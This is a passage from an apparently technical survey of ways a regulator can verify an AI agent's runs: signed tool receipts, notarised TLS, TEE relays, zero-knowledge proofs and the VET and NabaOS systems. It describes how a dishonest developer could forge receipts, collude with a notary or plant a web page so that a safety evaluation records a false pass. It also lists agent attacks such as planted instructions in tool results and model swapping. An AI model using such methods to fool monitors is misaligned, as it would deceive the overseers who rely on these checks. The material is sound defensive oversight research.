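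A false or unverifiable step also affects every step after it. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) describes this problem for chains of agents that pass their output to one another. If the monitor can't verify one agent, it can still confirm that the later agents processed what they received, but not that what they received was correct. Similarly, if the search result in run 4,217 is false, a valid proof of the reply shows only how M-1 responded to false information.

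Re-running the model steps is harder when an agent uses a commercial model service, because the monitor can't control the batch size. Zhou repeatedly sent the same prompts to nine models at temperature zero and compared the replies character by character. On average, two replies from Claude Haiku 4.5 matched in 98.7% of positions, but two from Kimi K2.5 matched in 17%, not far above the 11% for replies from different models. The comparison would therefore be a poor check on an agent that used Kimi. It also exaggerates small differences, because one extra word shifts every character after it.

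### Receipts from the search company

The search company could sign each page it returns. If the request includes s2 and the company signs s2 together with the page, the developer can't reuse the page in another run.

The monitor has to check whose key made the signature. *Notarized Agents* (2026) surveys several receipt projects for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. In one of them, Signet, the tool's server signs its responses with its own key. The software that accompanies Farley's draft instead signs at a proxy between the agent and the tool, on behalf of whoever runs the proxy. If the developer runs it, the receipt is only the developer's own claim about the tool call.

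*Epistemic Guard* (2026) describes another proxy of this type. The proxy removes the signing keys from the settings it passes to the tool's server, so a hacked tool can't forge receipts. It also distinguishes a completed call from one that failed, one that the tool rejected before starting, and one that crashed midway. These protections are useful to an honest developer, but they don't stop a dishonest one from forging receipts, because the developer has the keys.

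Signing takes very little computation, but the developer can't add this evidence alone because the search company has to provide the signatures.

### Notarised web connections

A notarised connection needs no help from the search company. It works with TLS, the protocol that protects ordinary web connections.

In TLS, the developer's computer and the company's server agree on secret session keys, which they use to encrypt each message and to compute a code that shows nobody has altered it. The developer can tell from the code that a page came from the server, since no outsider has the keys. But the code doesn't prove this to anyone else, because the developer could have written the page and computed a valid code for it. TLSNotary's *Zero-knowledge ≠ trustless* (2026) compares a saved TLS session to a screenshot, which anyone could have edited.

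TLSNotary, a project of the Ethereum Foundation, adds a witness called a notary to the connection:

1. The developer's computer and the notary open the connection together. Each holds a share of the session keys, and neither knows the whole. If a key were the single digit 7, for example, the developer might hold 9 and the notary 8, which add up to 17. Neither share alone reveals the last digit of the sum.
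2. They encrypt the search request using multi-party computation, a method that lets them compute a result from their shares without showing them to each other. The search company sees an ordinary connection.
3. The company sends back the encrypted page. The developer can read it but can't substitute another, and the notary can't read it.
4. The notary signs commitments to the exchanged data and the server's identity.
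5. The developer gives the regulator the signed statement and opens the commitments, except for private details such as its password for the search service. The regulator checks the notary's signature and the server's identity, then compares the page with the one in s3.

The regulator should insist on seeing the whole page. Otherwise, the developer could hide a sentence that changes its meaning.

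**Collusion.** If the notary gives the developer its share of the keys, the two can forge a page together, and nobody can detect this afterwards. The regulator can avoid this risk by acting as the notary itself, but then it must be online for all 10,000 searches. If it uses another notary, it must trust that notary absolutely, as *A Comprehensive Review of TLSNotary Protocol* (2024) puts it.

The regulator could also require statements from several notaries. TLSNotary (2023) points out that one honest notary is enough if all of them must sign. Splitting one notary's role among several organisations would be better, but TLSNotary says this isn't practical yet, so each notary would probably need its own connection. The search company might then return a different page each time. Some projects make notaries deposit money that they lose if they misbehave, which raises the penalty *L* for a covert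 adversary.

TLSNotary also has a faster mode, in which the notary passes the encrypted traffic between the developer and the server. The developer later proves in zero knowledge what the traffic contained. This mode relies on the developer being unable to interfere with the network between the notary and the server. TLSNotary currently supports only TLS 1.2, so it can't notarise a site that accepts only the newer TLS 1.3.

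### Tools and relays inside a TEE

The developer could instead send its searches through a small relay program in a TEE. The relay fetches the page and signs it together with the request, using an attested key. The search company again doesn't have to change anything.

Unlike a notary, the relay handles readable text, so a broken TEE could leak passwords and prompts as well as sign false pages. Grigor and colleagues therefore recommend relays mainly for public data such as prices. The relay should run on a machine that the developer can't physically access, because physical attacks can break TEEs.

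If the developer can run the tool's software, as with a search over a fixed set of documents, the developer can put the whole tool inside the TEE. The attestation then helps show how the tool computed its answer, as well as which server sent it. Grigor and colleagues put the overhead of running software in a TEE at up to about 30%.

They also measured relays and notarised connections, using model services instead of search engines. Each request was 500 bytes and each reply about one kilobyte. The table gives the time per message in seconds.

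| Service | Direct | TEE relay | Notarised, 1st message | Notarised, 32nd message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.2 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 7.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 6.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.6 | 4.7 | 5.3 | 8.9 |
| Mistral 3B | 0.75 | 0.76 | 1.3 | 5.9 |
| Mistral 8B | 0.90 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 6.0 |

Setting up the notarised connections added about 1.5 seconds. Later messages were slower because each request to a model repeats the whole conversation, and notarising more data takes longer. A search doesn't repeat the conversation, so notarising each one should take about as long as notarising a first message.

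A single notarised call therefore takes about two seconds longer than a direct one. This adds less than six hours to the example evaluation if the developer makes the 10,000 searches one at a time, while a relay would add less than half an hour. Size limits could be a bigger problem than the delay. The test notaries handled at most 64 kilobytes in each direction, and a public one allowed only 16 kilobytes for the reply, so many web pages wouldn't fit.

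### VET: a separate check for each component

Grigor and colleagues combine these methods in a framework called VET (Verifiable Execution Traces), which is meant to let users check an agent without trusting the company that hosts it. They cite cases in which developers impersonated their own agents for financial gain. Each agent has an identity document that lists its model and tools, how to check each one, and the keys the monitor needs. The document also contains digests of the rules for building requests and reading replies. The monitor can apply these rules itself to check that part of the harness.

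Grigor and colleagues tested VET on a trading agent called VeriTrade. The agent gets cryptocurrency prices and prediction-market data through a TEE relay, and gets a decision from Claude Haiku 4.5 over a notarised connection. It submits the evidence with each trade. A decision took 5.8 seconds on average, compared with 4.2 seconds when the model's replies also came through a relay. They accepted the delay to keep the agent's prompts and password away from the relay.

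VET assumes the model's provider is honest. A notarised connection shows that the provider's server sent the reply, but not which model wrote it. In the example, the developer runs M-1 on its own server, so notarising that connection would add almost nothing to the developer's signature. The M-1 links still need a proof, a re-run or an attestation. VET also doesn't stop the host from presenting old evidence as new or showing only favourable runs.

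### Binding Agent ID: a proof for each turn

*Binding Agent ID* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that uses zero-knowledge proofs for the harness. The agent's program runs in a zkVM, and a commitment to the program is part of the agent's identity. The first proof shows that the user's face matches the owner's stored template, and the second shows that the agent's settings match a version registered on a blockchain. The agent then makes one proof per turn. Each proof also verifies the one before it, so the monitor needs to check only the last proof to know that nobody removed or reordered earlier turns.

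Proving each turn took 38 to 40 seconds on a computer with an Apple M1 chip. The final proof for a three-turn run was 1.2 MB, with each turn adding about 250 KB, and took 93 milliseconds to check. If run 4,217 counts as two turns, one for the search and one for the reply, and the other runs are the same length, proving all 10,000 would take the same computer about nine days.

Lin and colleagues treat the model as an outside service that the agent reaches over TLS, so these proofs don't cover the model's computation, although Zhou describes the system as proving a whole model's computation in about 120 seconds.

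The method for verifying such outside answers also looks weak. Inside the zkVM, the program checks the server's certificate, derives the session key, decrypts the answer and checks its authentication code. The description doesn't mention a third party that witnesses the connection. Without one, a dishonest developer could open a genuine connection to the search company, encrypt an invented page with the session key and pass every check.

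### Proof of Execution: permission for each action

Proof of Execution, the system that records an agent's actions before they take effect, also checks whether the agent had permission for them. A gateway approves or denies each requested action, and the recorder signs every event and links it to the previous one. A checker then confirms that each action has a matching approval and that no denied request had a recorded effect.

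Rhodes and Kang measured a prototype on one computer. It added about 2.7 milliseconds to each run, which was 66% of a very short task but 4% of a batch of 50 parallel ones. A typical record of eight events took up 1.1 kilobytes after compression. That excludes the tool answers needed for a replay, which could make the record 10 to 100 times larger for an agent that reads long texts.

The checker rejected every altered record and every action that had bypassed the gateway, in 10,000 trials of each. Rhodes and Kang say this confirms the mechanism works but doesn't show that it would stop an attacker with the signing keys. They assume the gateway's and recorder's keys are safe. In the example, the developer would hold these keys and could sign a false history from the start. A replay also uses the stored search result, so it can show that the record is consistent but not that the search took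 place.

### Twelve attacks and three requirements

Zhou lists twelve attacks on agents and argues that a system needs three protections to deal with all of them:

- *Identity*: a certificate names the agent's model and all its tools, and any change makes it invalid.
- *Verifiable behaviour*: someone can check that the agent ran the declared model, through a re-run, a TEE or a proof.
- *Auditable interaction*: both sides sign each exchange, and a hash chain links the records.

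The table shows which attacks remain possible if one protection is missing.

| Missing protection | Attacks that remain |
|---|---|
| Identity | Adding a tool unnoticed, changing a tool's code, granting another agent too much authority, forging certificates, delegating too many times, pooling several agents' permissions |
| Verifiable behaviour | Swapping the model, shifting blame, hiding harmful links in the output |
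| Auditable interaction | Altering evidence, shifting blame, planting false content in tool results, planting instructions that hijack later steps |

Shifting blame appears twice because settling such a dispute requires both a record of who sent what and a check on what each agent computed. A system with only verifiable behaviour leaves ten of the twelve attacks open, so proofs of a model's replies are not enough to verify an agent.

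Zhou counts no attack as open when all three protections are in place. That is generous, because the system can't stop someone from planting false content or instructions in a tool result. The log only helps an investigator trace them afterwards. Zhou wrote both the list of attacks and the requirements, so a match between them doesn't show that the list is complete.

Zhou tried seven attacks on a five-agent research assistant that used Claude. The detection system caught all seven and raised no false alarms in 90 normal runs. It added about 10 milliseconds to runs that lasted about a minute. In the model-swap test, the system had information showing that the agent was using a different model from the one in its certificate. But a dishonest developer could report the certified model's name while running another model, and exposing that would require a re-run, an attestation or a proof.

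### Receipts or proofs

Basu (2026) argues in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* that lightweight receipts suit personal assistants and other interactive agents better than zero-knowledge proofs do. Users of these agents expect an answer within seconds, while proof systems such as zkAgent take minutes per query. Users are also more likely to worry about false statements than about a swapped model. A proof that the model wrote "you have three emails from Alice" would be valid even if the assistant never opened the mailbox.

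In Basu's NabaOS, the software around the model calls each tool and makes a receipt containing digests of the tool's input and output, the number of results and some key facts. The system compares the receipt with the model's claims. It also labels claims using categories from the Nyāya school of Indian philosophy, such as direct observation and inference. A user can then tell that "Alice sent three emails" comes from the mailbox, while "Alice seems worried" is the model's interpretation.

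Basu tested this on 1,800 artificial scenarios in four languages. Two thirds of the scenarios contained planted errors. NabaOS caught 91% of the errors, wrongly flagged 4% of the clean scenarios and took 12 milliseconds per reply. The best alternative caught 68% of the errors. NabaOS caught 94% of invented tool calls but only 78% of invented sources, because checking a source can require fetching a web page that has changed or blocks access. Basu acknowledges that real errors may be subtler than planted ones.

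The main objection to Basu's argument is that receipts show what a tool returned but don't prove that M-1 wrote the reply. Basu accepts that proofs verify something different and suggests that developers could use both receipts and proofs.

The larger problem for an outside monitor is that the developer could make a receipt for a search that never happened. NabaOS authenticates receipts with HMAC, which uses the same secret key to make and check each code, and the system keeps this key from the model but not from the developer. As Basu defines it, the code covers the digests but not the number of results or the key facts, so a checker should work out both again from the tool's output.

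Speed matters less for a safety log than for a conversation, because the developer can produce proofs for run 4,217 after it ends. The regulator could therefore ask for the search company's signed receipts and for proofs or re-runs of a sample of M-1's replies.

### A genuine page can be false

All three ways of checking the search result can show at most that a named site sent a certain page. TLSNotary says its protocol doesn't solve the "oracle problem", the difficulty of getting trustworthy facts about the outside world into a computer system. If the search company returns a page with false information, the signature will still be valid, whether it comes from the company, a notary or a TEE.

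A dishonest developer can exploit this without corrupting anyone. It could state on a page of its own website that answering a certain test question is illegal, and configure the harness to search that site. M-1 reads the page and refuses to answer. The regulator then receives a genuine page, a valid proof of the reply and a correct "pass", although M-1 might have answered if it had read a different page.

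The regulator can compare several sources when a fact matters, but they may all have copied the same mistake. In a safety evaluation, the regulator can choose the pages itself and have the developer include their digests in the test plan. The developer then can't plant a page, but the evaluation no longer tests how M-1 behaves with live search results.
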